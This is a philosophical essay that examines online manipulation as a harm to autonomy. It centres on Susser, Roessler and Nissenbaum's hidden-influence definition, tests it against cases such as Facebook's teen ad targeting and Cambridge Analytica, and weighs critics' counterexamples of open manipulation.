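# Online manipulation and autonomy: when influence undermines a person's own reasons for acting

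## Autonomy, influence and the origins of the account

Online manipulation is the use of information technology to steer people's decisions without their noticing. Critics have accused advertisers, employers and political campaigns of it, and they usually point to the results, such as people overpaying, buying what they do not need, or voting because of a message designed around their fears. Some philosophers and lawyers think the main wrong is instead the damage to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one recognises and can endorse. Their view has two main versions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object to hidden influence on a person's decisions. Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, worry about whole digital environments that make people predictable and, worse, programmable.

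In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to Dixit, in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the company's algorithms could work out when users as young as 14 felt "anxious", "useless" or a "failure" from what they posted and whom they interacted with. Advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Facebook's analysts had also found a weekly pattern, with Monday to Thursday for building confidence and the weekend for showing off achievements. Cabulea (2017), in *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth*, reported that the data came from more than six million young people.

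Facebook, in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), called the story misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used the research to target advertisements. In April 2025 Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned that denial in a letter to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, had told his office that the company detected when a teenage girl deleted a selfie and let advertisers offer her beauty products and weight-loss supplements. Grassley also quoted internal messages in which a Facebook vice president asked whether the company really could not confirm that it did not target people's insecurity. The deputy chief privacy officer answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."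 The exchange shows that senior staff did not trust a flat denial, but not that any advertiser bought access to unhappy teenagers. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that Meta has dismissed Wynn-Williams's memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations.

We can ask the moral question before we know those facts. Suppose an advertiser does use such knowledge. A fourteen-year-old girl deletes a photograph of herself, and a minute later she sees an advertisement for a face cream. She buys the cream at the ordinary price, it works, and she is pleased with it. Has anyone wronged her?

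If the only objection to such advertising is that it costs people money, there is probably nothing wrong with it in this case. The legal scholar Ryan Calo thinks digital influence should raise concern when the influencer's interests diverge from the target's, and here they hardly do. Susser and colleagues agree that harm to someone's interests can be reason enough to condemn a practice, but they think this objection alone misses the main problem. Some manipulative practices leave the target better off, and people still object to them. Their shorter companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), compares protecting only consumers' finances to treating symptoms while ignoring the cause. They take the cause to be an injury to autonomy, so their objection depends largely on what autonomy is.

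### Autonomy and its two conditions

Susser and colleagues start from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that the idea behind personal autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". Raz sees a person as only part author of their life, because upbringing, luck and other people also shape it. This authorship covers large choices, such as whom to live with or whether to have children, but also small ones, so even the choice of a face cream can matter. Susser and colleagues add that without some such notion, nobody could ascribe an action to a person or hold the person responsible for it.

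The account draws on a distinction from the philosopher John Christman to make the idea of autonomy usable. The competency condition requires that a person be able to deliberate, form intentions and act on them, which takes emotional and social abilities as well as intellectual ones. The authenticity condition requires that the person be able, on reflection, to endorse the values, desires and goals behind the action as their own. Someone having a panic attack may fail the competency condition. A smoker who carefully plans the week's cigarettes while wishing to be rid of the craving deliberates well enough, but fails the authenticity condition because he disowns the desire he is serving.

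Critics of such conceptions have long objected that hardly anyone lives this way, since people act from habit and feeling and few examine their motives before making everyday choices. Susser and colleagues concede most of this. They count emotions, convictions and experience as part of deliberation, and they require only that a person, even without having reflected on every step, could give a rough account of the reasons behind the action if asked and stand by them. They leave open whether delusional or irrational reasons would suffice.

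The concession makes autonomy realistic, but it also creates a problem, because people can often produce a respectable reason after the fact. The girl with the face cream could truthfully say that she wanted clearer skin. If any presentable reason were enough, her choice would easily meet the condition. The condition bears on her case only if the reasons she can give must be the ones that moved her, which is how Susser and colleagues word it. She may have no idea that an advertiser picked that minute because she had just deleted the photograph.

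Susser and colleagues' conception of autonomy is also relational, a term they take from the feminist philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar. On relational accounts, people learn to reflect from those who bring them up, and they choose among options that their society makes available. Society can also narrow their choices, and Susser and colleagues give the example of girls who hear that women are "better suited" to careers other than medicine. They do not treat this as manipulation in their sense, because nobody is using information about a particular girl to target her particular weaknesses, and it is hard to identify who profits from a stereotype. They do not call it harmless either, but they think it needs other theoretical tools.

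If autonomy is relational, social influence is a normal part of it and not in itself a threat. The advertiser cannot be at fault merely for affecting what the girl does, because her friends affect it far more. Precise targeting alone does not put the advertiser at fault either, because a good teacher also fits advice to one pupil and draws on what she knows of that pupil's fears. Anyone who holds the autonomy view must therefore explain which influences undermine autonomy.

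### Three older theories of manipulation

Philosophers worked on that problem before online platforms existed, though until recently they seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. It came up in passing, for instance when medical ethicists asked what invalidates a patient's consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. He sorts most answers to the first question into three rough families.

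One family of accounts treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Noggle's example is a subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that sends people to the shop without any thought. He doubts that subliminal advertising works like this, but if it did, it would be a clear case. It is hard to say how much bypassing is enough. Taken literally, the definition excludes nearly all everyday manipulation, since the target of a guilt trip, for example, is still thinking. If the definition covers every non-rational influence, wearing a good suit to a job interview counts as manipulation.

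In a different family of accounts, manipulation is trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. The standard example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. Deception is then one of several kinds of manipulation. This view does not explain why nagging seems manipulative to many people. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is not hiding anything or leading the parent into error.

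Nagging fits better with theories that treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, where coercion means leaving the person only one acceptable option. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a physician who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he should take it, but he does so to stay on good terms with her. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that *some* manipulation works like this, so their accounts supplement the other theories more than they compete with them.

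The face cream example shows why someone might want a further theory. The girl thinks before she buys, so the advertisement has not literally bypassed her reason. She faces no penalty for ignoring it, and she believes nothing false about the cream. A defender of the trickery theory could reply that the advertiser inflated her insecurity beyond what was fitting. That may be true in some cases, but in others the advertiser may only have timed the message to an insecurity she already felt.

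Susser and colleagues hold that hidden influence is what matters in manipulation, and they describe their view as closest to the trickery account. Noggle classes it with accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason, because an unnoticed influence never enters conscious deliberation. Either classification is defensible, and Noggle warns that his categories are rough. For Susser and colleagues, a manipulated person can still decide rationally but is less aware of what is shaping the decision. Their account does not seem to cover the physician's open displeasure, since the patient can see exactly what the physician is doing.

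### The works of 2018 and 2019

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, spent about five years on *Re-Engineering Humanity* and built it partly from earlier articles. One of these, Frischmann's *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off* (2016), already treated the subject as a constitutional problem that legal scholars had mostly overlooked. They use "techno-social engineering" for processes in which technology and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. As an example, they discuss the household of the technology writer Farhad Manjoo, who likened Amazon's voice assistant to a butler. They reply that the device also trains its owner to run a home and make purchases in the way Amazon designed.

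They submitted the manuscript in the autumn of 2017, and Cambridge University Press published the book in April 2018, a month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Cambridge Analytica was a political advertising firm whose data came from a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand American voters took the quiz for a few dollars each, and a feature that Facebook has since withdrawn also gave access to their friends' accounts, possibly 87 million in all. The firm boasted that it had personality profiles of some 220 million US voters. One of its founders, Christopher Wylie, said that it had set out to target people's "inner demons".

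That scandal is the background to work by Daniel Susser, then at Pennsylvania State University, Beate Roessler of the University of Amsterdam and Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. They discussed drafts at conferences in 2018 and published two papers in 2019, a shorter one for policymakers in *Internet Policy Review* in June and a longer one in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*. Susser and colleagues doubt that Cambridge Analytica decided the 2016 presidential election, but call it "incontrovertible" that its efforts worked at some level. Their evidence, largely the firm's own boasts and other researchers' experiment on clicks and purchases, does not support so strong a claim. This matters little to their argument, because they want to know what would make such a practice manipulative, and a practice can be manipulative without succeeding.

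Susser and colleagues present their papers as a complement to *Re-Engineering Humanity* with a much narrower target. They write that the notion of techno-social engineering is "too big to wield surgically". It covers fitness trackers, self-driving cars and viral media, so it is little help to a regulator deciding whether a particular advertising campaign is acceptable.

### Freedoms and harms

The two groups also differ in how their views bear on rights. Frischmann and Selinger claim freedoms in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), a reworking of the book's chapter *To What End?* (2018). They start from the premise that people hold different and justifiable views of the good life. They argue that a society should therefore build a world in which people can pursue those different lives, and that this commits it to two ideals. One is the freedom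 to be off, meaning not always connected. The other is freedom from engineered determinism, their name for a built environment that makes people's beliefs, preferences and conduct predictable and programmable.

Each freedom has a negative and a positive side. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, and positive liberty is the actual possibility of taking control of one's life. An employee who may switch her phone off in the evening has the negative liberty, because nobody stops her. But if her employer gives the best shifts to whoever answers first, she has much less of the positive liberty. Her complaint is about how somebody arranged her surroundings, and it doesn't depend on anyone having deceived her or hidden anything from her. The two freedoms are therefore demands on whoever builds such surroundings. Frischmann and Selinger mostly call them ideals, to which people are committed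 "ethically and politically", and write of a "right to turn off" only in the chapter's summary.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation always carries a harm, but they state that they have not shown it to be wrong in every case. They allow that a benefit can outweigh the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save that person's life. At one point they write that manipulation "violates its target's autonomy", which suggests a right, but their argument supports only the weaker claim about harm.

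Harming someone does not necessarily breach their rights. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from another baker harms him, perhaps badly, without breaching his rights. To establish a right against manipulation, one would have to show that people have a claim on others not to influence them in this way, say who bears the corresponding duty, and explain why the claim holds even where the influence would do good on balance. The 2019 papers argue that manipulation is a harm but do not argue for a right against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed such a right in 2025.

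## How the account separates persuasion from manipulation

Anyone who objects to manipulation must be able to tell it from the ordinary influence that people have on one another. Many writers on digital advertising use "persuasion" for every way of changing a mind, from making an argument to threatening someone with a gun, and then have to explain how persuasion went from good to bad. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead use "influence" as the neutral word and keep "persuasion" for rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives that the person can weigh.

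### The manager of the car dealership

The two ways to influence a decision are to change the options a person has and to change how the person understands them. Susser and colleagues illustrate both with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late in summer.

A store manager who wants her staff to work late first argues that shoppers stay out later on long summer days, so a late shift brings more chances of a commission. Her argument changes how the staff see their options, but not the options themselves. If it fails, she can offer overtime pay, which changes the options by making a late shift worth more. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and may still decide that an evening at home is worth more than the money.

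Next she threatens to fire anyone who leaves on time or, in the extreme version, puts a gun to their heads. She has changed their options again, but this time it is coercion because she has left only one acceptable option. Whether a threat is coercive depends partly on the person's circumstances. The threat of dismissal may coerce someone with no other prospects but not a colleague who has another job waiting.

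An employee who gives in to such a threat still makes the decision herself. She understands the threat, sees that she has no acceptable alternative, and can explain why she stayed. A few people resist even threats of death, like the Germans who refused to give up their Jewish neighbours. Coercion takes away a person's acceptable alternatives, but like persuasion, it works only because the person can still think.

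Finally, the manager deceives her staff by threatening to fire them when she has no authority to do so, or by using a convincing fake gun. Their options haven't changed, since they could still walk out without consequence. They know that she is influencing them, but she has misled them about how, which makes this manipulation. The real threat and the false one may cause the same fear and lead to the same late shift, but only the employee who faced the real threat is right about why she had to stay. Susser and colleagues write that a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels played.

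Manipulators often rearrange people's options as well as changing how people understand them. They do this to affect people's thinking, as when a website places an advertisement made to look like a news article. So secrecy separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion.

### What counts as hidden

In the longer, Georgetown paper, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence on someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour is hidden if the person is not consciously aware of it, or if it thwarts their capacity to become aware of it "by undermining usually reliable assumptions".

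The clause about assumptions answers an objection from Cass Sunstein, who thinks that manipulation is usually hidden but that nobody can say exactly what has to be out in the open. Susser and colleagues think that governments that put graphic health warnings on cigarette packs need not also explain the psychology that makes the pictures work. Nobody knows everything that shapes their decisions, and people manage because their assumptions are mostly right. A smoker correctly assumes that the health authorities want to inform him and disgust him a little, so the influence is open. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the picture and the disgust would be the same, but the influence would be hidden because the smoker would be wrong about why the picture was there.

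This example stretches the definition a long way. The smoker sees the picture, feels the disgust and knows that somebody wants him to stop smoking. Only the ulterior purpose is secret, and ulterior purposes are common. A woman who recommends a restaurant to her friends because she likes one of the waiters has one too. The account could exclude her by counting only purposes the target would want to consider, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do not add this limit.

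The account requires manipulation to be intentional. A sunny day may put shoppers in a good mood and lead them to spend more without their noticing, but nobody has manipulated them. People know that some causes of their behaviour lie outside their awareness, but they do not expect deliberate meddling. They assume, and ought to be able to assume, that nobody is deceiving them as Descartes' evil demon deceives a thinker by feeding him false experiences, or as the man in the film *The Truman Show* is deceived into thinking a television studio is his town. The requirement also deals with an example from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who points out in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that a patient may fail to notice what a nurse is doing during an operation, and that the nurse is not manipulating anyone, because she isn't trying to hide it.

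Susser and colleagues begin by asking whether a manipulator must impose the influence intentionally, but they end by saying that the manipulator must intend it to be hidden, which is a stricter condition. A shopkeeper who plays slow music so that customers will linger intends to influence them, but she may not care whether they notice. If she doesn't, she is not manipulating them under the stricter condition, even though they may be just as unaware of the influence as if she had tried to hide it. Much commercial design is probably like this, and software that has no intentions is an even harder case.

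### Two evenings with martinis

The older theories treat manipulation as bypassing reason or as trickery. On both views, influence is manipulative because the target's thinking goes wrong, not because the influence is secret. Susser and colleagues respond with two stories about drinking. They argue mainly against Robert Noggle, whose 1996 version of the trickery theory also covers making people want what they have no reason to want.

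In one example, a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. Her friends know this, but they don't want to feel like lushes, so they keep putting the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. On Noggle's theory, this looks like manipulation because they have made her want something she should not have. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum disagree ("Surely not"). They argue that her friends coerced her if she could not resist, and that she acted on a bad reason if she could. Either way, she knew what her friends were doing. She could weigh it, resist it or go home, and even if she lost a struggle with herself, she made the final choice.

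In the other story, the woman also worries about gaining weight. Different friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking, though she agrees she should not. They share articles on Facebook and Twitter about the calories in alcohol and the correlation between drinking and weight gain, knowing she will probably see them. She reads the articles, suspects nothing and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues hold that her friends manipulated her, even though she made the better decision by her own standards.

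If both verdicts are right, manipulating people is not the same as making them decide badly. The friends with the tray openly push her towards a worse decision, while the friends with the articles secretly push her towards a better one. The test on this account is therefore whether people are aware of the influence, which means they can be moved irrationally without being manipulated and can decide quite rationally even when they are manipulated.

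I accept that the tray of martinis is not manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, but the explanation is weak. A woman who cannot resist a martini lacks self-control, but she is not coerced in the way the sales staff are, because refusing is still an acceptable option, and in fact the better one. Waving a drink at her also hardly gives her a reason to take it. Open temptation seems to fall between persuasion and coercion, and critics who regard open guilt trips as manipulation use this gap.

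The verdict on the planted articles is harder to accept, because the articles are true and bear on something the woman already cares about. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that this is no defence, since people can also manipulate others with good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. In another, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively, so that she can win and carry out a climate policy that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks that manipulators care whether a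 reason works, and that whether it is also a good reason is incidental to them.

His cases show that giving true and relevant reasons does not by itself clear the friends of manipulation. But the cases are convincing largely because of features that the martini story lacks. James wants his cousin dead, and the candidate wants power for a purpose her voters would reject, whereas the friends want the woman to do what she thinks she should do.

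Susser and colleagues say that if she found out what her friends had done, she would realise that "someone else's reasons" had motivated her. This confuses her friends' reasons with her own. Her friends posted the articles to stop her drinking, but she stayed sober because of the calories, and she could correctly say so if anyone asked. If the girl who bought the face cream were asked why she bought it, her answer would leave out much of what moved her.

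The woman does not know why her friends posted the articles, which matters most if the selection was slanted. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion and argues for it with good reasons, but deliberately withholds a fact because the listener might take it as evidence for the other side. Breakey calls this rational manipulation if the listener has no compelling reason to expect it. By his standard, the friends would have manipulated her if they had withheld a sound opposing study for fear that it would mislead her, but not if they merely shared the most telling articles they knew. Breakey also uses a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can work only without the other person's understanding and consent. The friends might well pass, because telling her why they were posting the articles might have annoyed her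 but would not have changed the facts about calories.

The friends do meet the definition, since people usually assume that their friends post things for everyone, not as part of a plan aimed at one reader. But the definition also covers a father who leaves the newspaper open at a report on motorcycle accidents for his son to find. In their shorter paper, Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may come in degrees. On that view, the friends manipulated the woman slightly, which is more plausible than the claim that they did the same kind of thing as the manager with the fake gun.

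### Whether manipulation needs a weakness to exploit

The two 2019 papers define manipulation slightly differently. In the Georgetown paper, hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition, and exploiting someone's vulnerabilities is a means of imposing a hidden influence. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decision-making "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities".

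The friends with the articles hid their plan, so the Georgetown definition covers them. Under the shorter paper's definition, one would also have to show that the woman's worry about her weight is a vulnerability and not just a sensible concern. Similarly, a regulator using the Georgetown definition would only have to show that a firm deliberately hid its influence. Under the shorter paper's definition, the regulator would also have to identify the bias, mood or need that the firm was targeting. That is harder to prove, but this requirement avoids treating people who secretly supply good information as manipulators.

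How much the extra condition excludes depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Susser and colleagues describe the lack of perfect information as one, and say that deception exploits it. Since everyone lacks perfect information, almost all hidden influence would meet the condition, and the two definitions would cover nearly the same cases. The condition excludes more if a vulnerability has to be something that leads people to make decisions they would not stand by on reflection.

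The two papers also differ slightly on what counts as hidden. In the Georgetown paper, influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues also require that the target could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Slow music in a shop might meet the weaker requirement but fail the stricter one, because a customer who stopped to think about it would notice the music at once.

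### Why they judge practices

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that it occurs only if the attempt works. They compare it to deception. A man can lie without deceiving anyone if nobody believes him, and he can likewise try to manipulate someone and fail. To succeed, the attempt must affect how the target decides, but it need not change the decision. For example, an advertiser could manipulate a girl who would have bought the same face cream anyway. The political theorist Robert Goodin, by contrast, holds that manipulation makes people act against what would otherwise have been their will.

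Klenk objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the target when it should depend on the manipulator. Under the account, a car salesman who slyly appeals to a buyer's pride manipulates her if she doesn't notice but not if she sees through him, even though he does the same thing in both cases. Klenk also worries that this shifts responsibility onto victims, who could have prevented the manipulation by being more alert.

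The comparison with lying resolves most of this. A liar whom nobody believes has still lied and can be blamed for it, though he has deceived no one. Likewise, the salesman has engaged in a manipulative practice even if he has not manipulated this buyer. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues call attempted covertness "central to manipulation", but they say manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware. Klenk's reading, that the account rules out a definition in terms of attempts, is therefore too simple.

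Susser and colleagues also have a practical reason for looking at practices rather than individual cases. To prove that an advertisement manipulated one particular girl, an investigator would have to know what she believed, what she noticed and how the advertisement affected her. Usually nobody can find this out. They therefore ask whether a reasonable person should expect a strategy to result in manipulation, and they look for influence that is hidden, exploits vulnerabilities and is targeted. Only hiddenness is strictly necessary. Targeting makes matters worse because a strategy fitted to one person's weaknesses is more likely to work.

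Susser and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose contact details appear in a banner on a health website. This is unlikely to manipulate anyone, since the visitors are looking for that kind of service and can see what the banner is for. The advertisement would have all three marks if the doctor were a psychiatrist and it appeared only to people suspected of being depressed, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. The wording could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the advertisement. The face cream advertisement follows the same pattern as the psychiatrist's. The tray of martinis exploits a weakness and is aimed at one person, but it is not a manipulative practice, because the friends hide nothing.

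An investigator who looks at a firm's practices still has to establish whether the firm tried to conceal what it was doing and meant to exploit people's weaknesses. The firm's plans and its choice of audience can provide evidence of this, so the investigator does not have to reconstruct what went on in a teenager's mind.

### Deception and the selective use of truth

Deceiving people means causing them to hold false beliefs. Susser and colleagues treat this as a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. A man who wants his partner to clean the house might falsely say that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a rational decision based on a false premise. In the Georgetown paper, they say "nearly all" deception is manipulation. They don't name the exceptions, but one might be a lie that affects no decision,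 such as a train passenger lying about his job to a stranger.

A manipulator can also use the truth. During a disagreement, someone might casually mention something from the week before that their partner still feels guilty about, to wear the partner down. Gorin describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on a costly treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. The figure is correct, but he has steered her by how he framed it. The example still involves some deception, because she does not realise that he was never going to offer the treatment.

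Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, agrees that manipulation need not deceive, and says that deception could then be either a subset of manipulation or separate from it. Some of his examples involve open emotional manipulation, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not count as manipulation. Klenk argues that their account makes all manipulation deceptive in a broad sense, because a manipulator who hides his aims or methods misleads the target about them.

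The dispute is partly about what "deception" means. The girl probably has no belief about why the face cream advertisement appeared when it did, so the advertiser has deceived her in Klenk's broad sense but not in the narrow sense, which requires a false belief. The narrow sense is more useful here because a rule against false statements would prohibit the lie about the mother's visit but not an entirely accurate advertisement timed to a moment of insecurity.

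### Which nudges manipulate

A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently, without removing options or changing their incentives much. Many nudges rely on biases that people do not notice in themselves, so they can look a lot like manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, and that most of the nudges Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend are not hidden and do not exploit vulnerabilities.

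Nutrition labels are the easy case because shoppers know why the labels are there and the information helps them think. Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even a label may steer people, since the choice of what to print draws attention to health and away from taste. But shoppers can easily work that out, so the influence is not hidden.

Putting the healthier dishes at eye level in a cafeteria is a less clear case. Susser and colleagues call this "plausibly manipulative" because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and uses a bias. The manager could reply that something has to go at eye level. But an influence that would be innocent if it were accidental may not be innocent when it is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this well with a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle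 a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

Even so, the verdict on the cafeteria is doubtful under the shorter paper's own definition. A diner can see where the salad is and could easily guess why. A small sign saying the cafeteria puts healthy dishes first would remove most of the doubt. The layout is also the same for everyone, so it lacks the tailoring to individuals that makes manipulation most worrying. Susser and colleagues add that the layout may be justified even if it is manipulative.

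The state of Minnesota told its citizens that 90 per cent of them pay their taxes, in the hope that the rest would comply. The message was true, but Susser and colleagues think it may have been manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden. The purpose would be obvious in a letter from the tax office, but not in a newspaper story that officials had quietly arranged. It is also unclear whether the message exploits a weakness. Some people may just follow the crowd, but others may be willing to pay as long as most people do, and for them the figure is a relevant reason.

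Sunstein would sort these cases differently. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues reply that what is sufficient depends on one's values, which causes trouble in a case Sunstein discusses, where someone manipulates a kidnapper to save the victim. If the trick is justified, it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as it ought to have, and so it was not manipulation. Sunstein could answer that "sufficiently" refers to what deliberation normally requires, not to what is justified all things considered. But an advantage of the hidden-influence definition is that one can call the trick manipulation before deciding whether it was justified.

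### Questions to ask of a message

Someone who wants to apply the account to an advertisement, a notification or a friend's remark can ask the following questions in order.

1. Is anyone trying to change what I think or do? If nobody is, it is not manipulation on this account, however strongly it affects me.
2. Does the sender really leave me more than one acceptable option? If not, this is coercion. If I only believe that I have no alternative because the sender lied to me, it is manipulation.
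3. Can I tell who is behind the message, what they want, and roughly how it is supposed to work on me? If I can, and I am right, the influence is open.
4. If I can't, did the sender mean to keep me from knowing? The account requires this, although it may be hard to prove.
5. Does the message give me something to weigh, or does it rely on a bias, a mood or a need? If it gives me true and relevant reasons, has the sender deliberately kept back others that I would want to know?
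6. Did the sender choose me, or this moment, because of what they know about my weaknesses?
7. Would the message still work if the sender told me all this?

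## Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition implies that nobody can manipulate a person who sees what is going on. Many philosophers reject this, citing cases in which the influencer hides nothing.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a woman, Janice, who has booked a trip to New York City. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend together he keeps saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip. Klenk uses the case to argue against the hidden-influence definition, and adds that Janice might know exactly why her father is putting on such a show and would probably still give in.

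In a nastier case from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he doesn't hide what he is trying to do. After a stressful event, she takes a drink. She keeps drinking and misses days of work, and he gets the promotion.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, rejects definitions on which manipulation must go on behind the target's back, because a person may be "quite aware of being tempted" and the temptation may still be manipulative, and may still work. He counts it as manipulation when Satan, in the Gospels, finds Christ fasting in the wilderness, reminds him that he is hungry, and points out that he could turn the stones into bread.

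### Coerced, or moved by bad reasons

Susser and colleagues give the same answer to all three cases as they gave to the tray of martinis. They say that either the target could not resist, in which case the influencer coerced her, or she could have resisted and acted for bad reasons.

Neither option fits Christ, who resisted. But his case is a weak objection to the account, because Susser and colleagues think manipulation occurs only when the attempt works. They would deny that Satan manipulated Christ, whether or not Satan hid what he was doing. The other two cases are harder for the account to explain because the target gives in.

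Janice is not coerced under Susser and colleagues' own standard. They borrow it from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who thinks an incentive is irresistible only if withstanding it would take "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary". Plenty of people go on holiday against their parents' wishes. Susser and colleagues also hold that a person's feelings about an option do not determine whether it is acceptable, so the strength of Janice's guilt doesn't determine whether she is coerced.

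That leaves bad reasons, but the fear Janice's parents feel is a reason that a considerate daughter would give some weight. Mike's fault is that he keeps repeating it until it outweighs everything else. Even then, Janice may not be acting on a bad reason, such as an inflated view of how much her parents' fear matters. She may think throughout that the trip is sensible, and cancel because she can't face hearing about their fear again.

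The recovering alcoholic fits even less well. She has not concluded that drinking is a good idea, and she may think she shouldn't drink even as she picks up the glass. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Susser and colleagues would reply, as they do about the martinis, that someone who loses a struggle with herself has still made the final choice. But they also say that the manager manipulated the sales staff who stay late because of a fake gun, and those staff make the final choice too. Making the final choice therefore does not rule out manipulation. They would answer that the alcoholic, unlike the sales staff, knows what she is dealing with. That is true, but it only restates the claim that manipulation must be hidden, which the case was supposed to test.

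The two options therefore do not cover every case. A person can knowingly give in to an influence that did not persuade her, even though she could have resisted it.

A wartime case that Klenk borrows from the philosophers Krstić and Saville suggests another gap. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew that the promise was false and was meant to spread distrust. But white soldiers could not be sure what their black comrades believed, and distrust grew until the army withdrew the black units. As Krstić and Saville tell it, the Japanese deceived nobody, and once the distrust existed there was a real reason for the withdrawal. Susser and colleagues could say that the propagandists changed the Americans' situation, as an employer does by offering overtime. But their own scheme would then oddly classify the propaganda as persuasion.

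Klenk also offers two online cases. Zaire, an expert in targeted marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. This case is weak, since the advertisers presumably want to sell baby products and may not be trying to change her mind about having children. The case of Marianne, a moderate Republican, is more convincing. She knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to play on her emotions, but she still comes away more resentful of the Left.

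A defender of hiddenness could require only that the manipulator's *intention* be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such views. Radim Belohrad thinks manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to plausibly deny their real ones. Whitfield's version might cover Mike, who could say he was just telling his daughter how he felt, but it does not cover the colleague, who denies nothing, or a teenager who nags for a phone.

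Still, Susser and colleagues' reply raises a real problem for their critics, which Klenk calls the "demarcation dilemma". The critics must explain what is wrong with influence that the target sees and willingly goes along with, and why it isn't coercion if she goes along unwillingly. Requiring manipulation to be hidden answers both questions. Akrasia shows that some cases fall between willing agreement and coercion, but anyone who drops the requirement still has to say what open and hidden manipulation have in common.

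### What would have to be in the open

Cass Sunstein argues that influence can be manipulative, whether hidden or open, if it does not "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity for reflection. A rival who waves a drink at a recovering alcoholic is hardly inviting her to reflect, even though she can see what he is doing.

Sunstein also doubts that anyone can specify what has to be visible. Susser and colleagues reply that the warning on a cigarette packet is open because smokers rightly assume what it is for. That works for cigarette warnings, but it makes hiddenness depend on what people expect. Suppose that after enough scandals everyone assumes that advertisers time their messages to moments of unhappiness. The girl who deletes her photograph would then guess correctly why the face cream advertisement had appeared. The advertisement would no longer be hidden, even though it had not changed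 and might work just as well. If manipulation has to be hidden, an industry could therefore stop manipulating people merely by making them cynical.

Susser and colleagues could avoid this result because they write that people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is meddling with their decisions. On this view, an influence can count as hidden when it violates an assumption people are entitled to make, even if they have learned not to make it, but what they are entitled to assume is a moral question.

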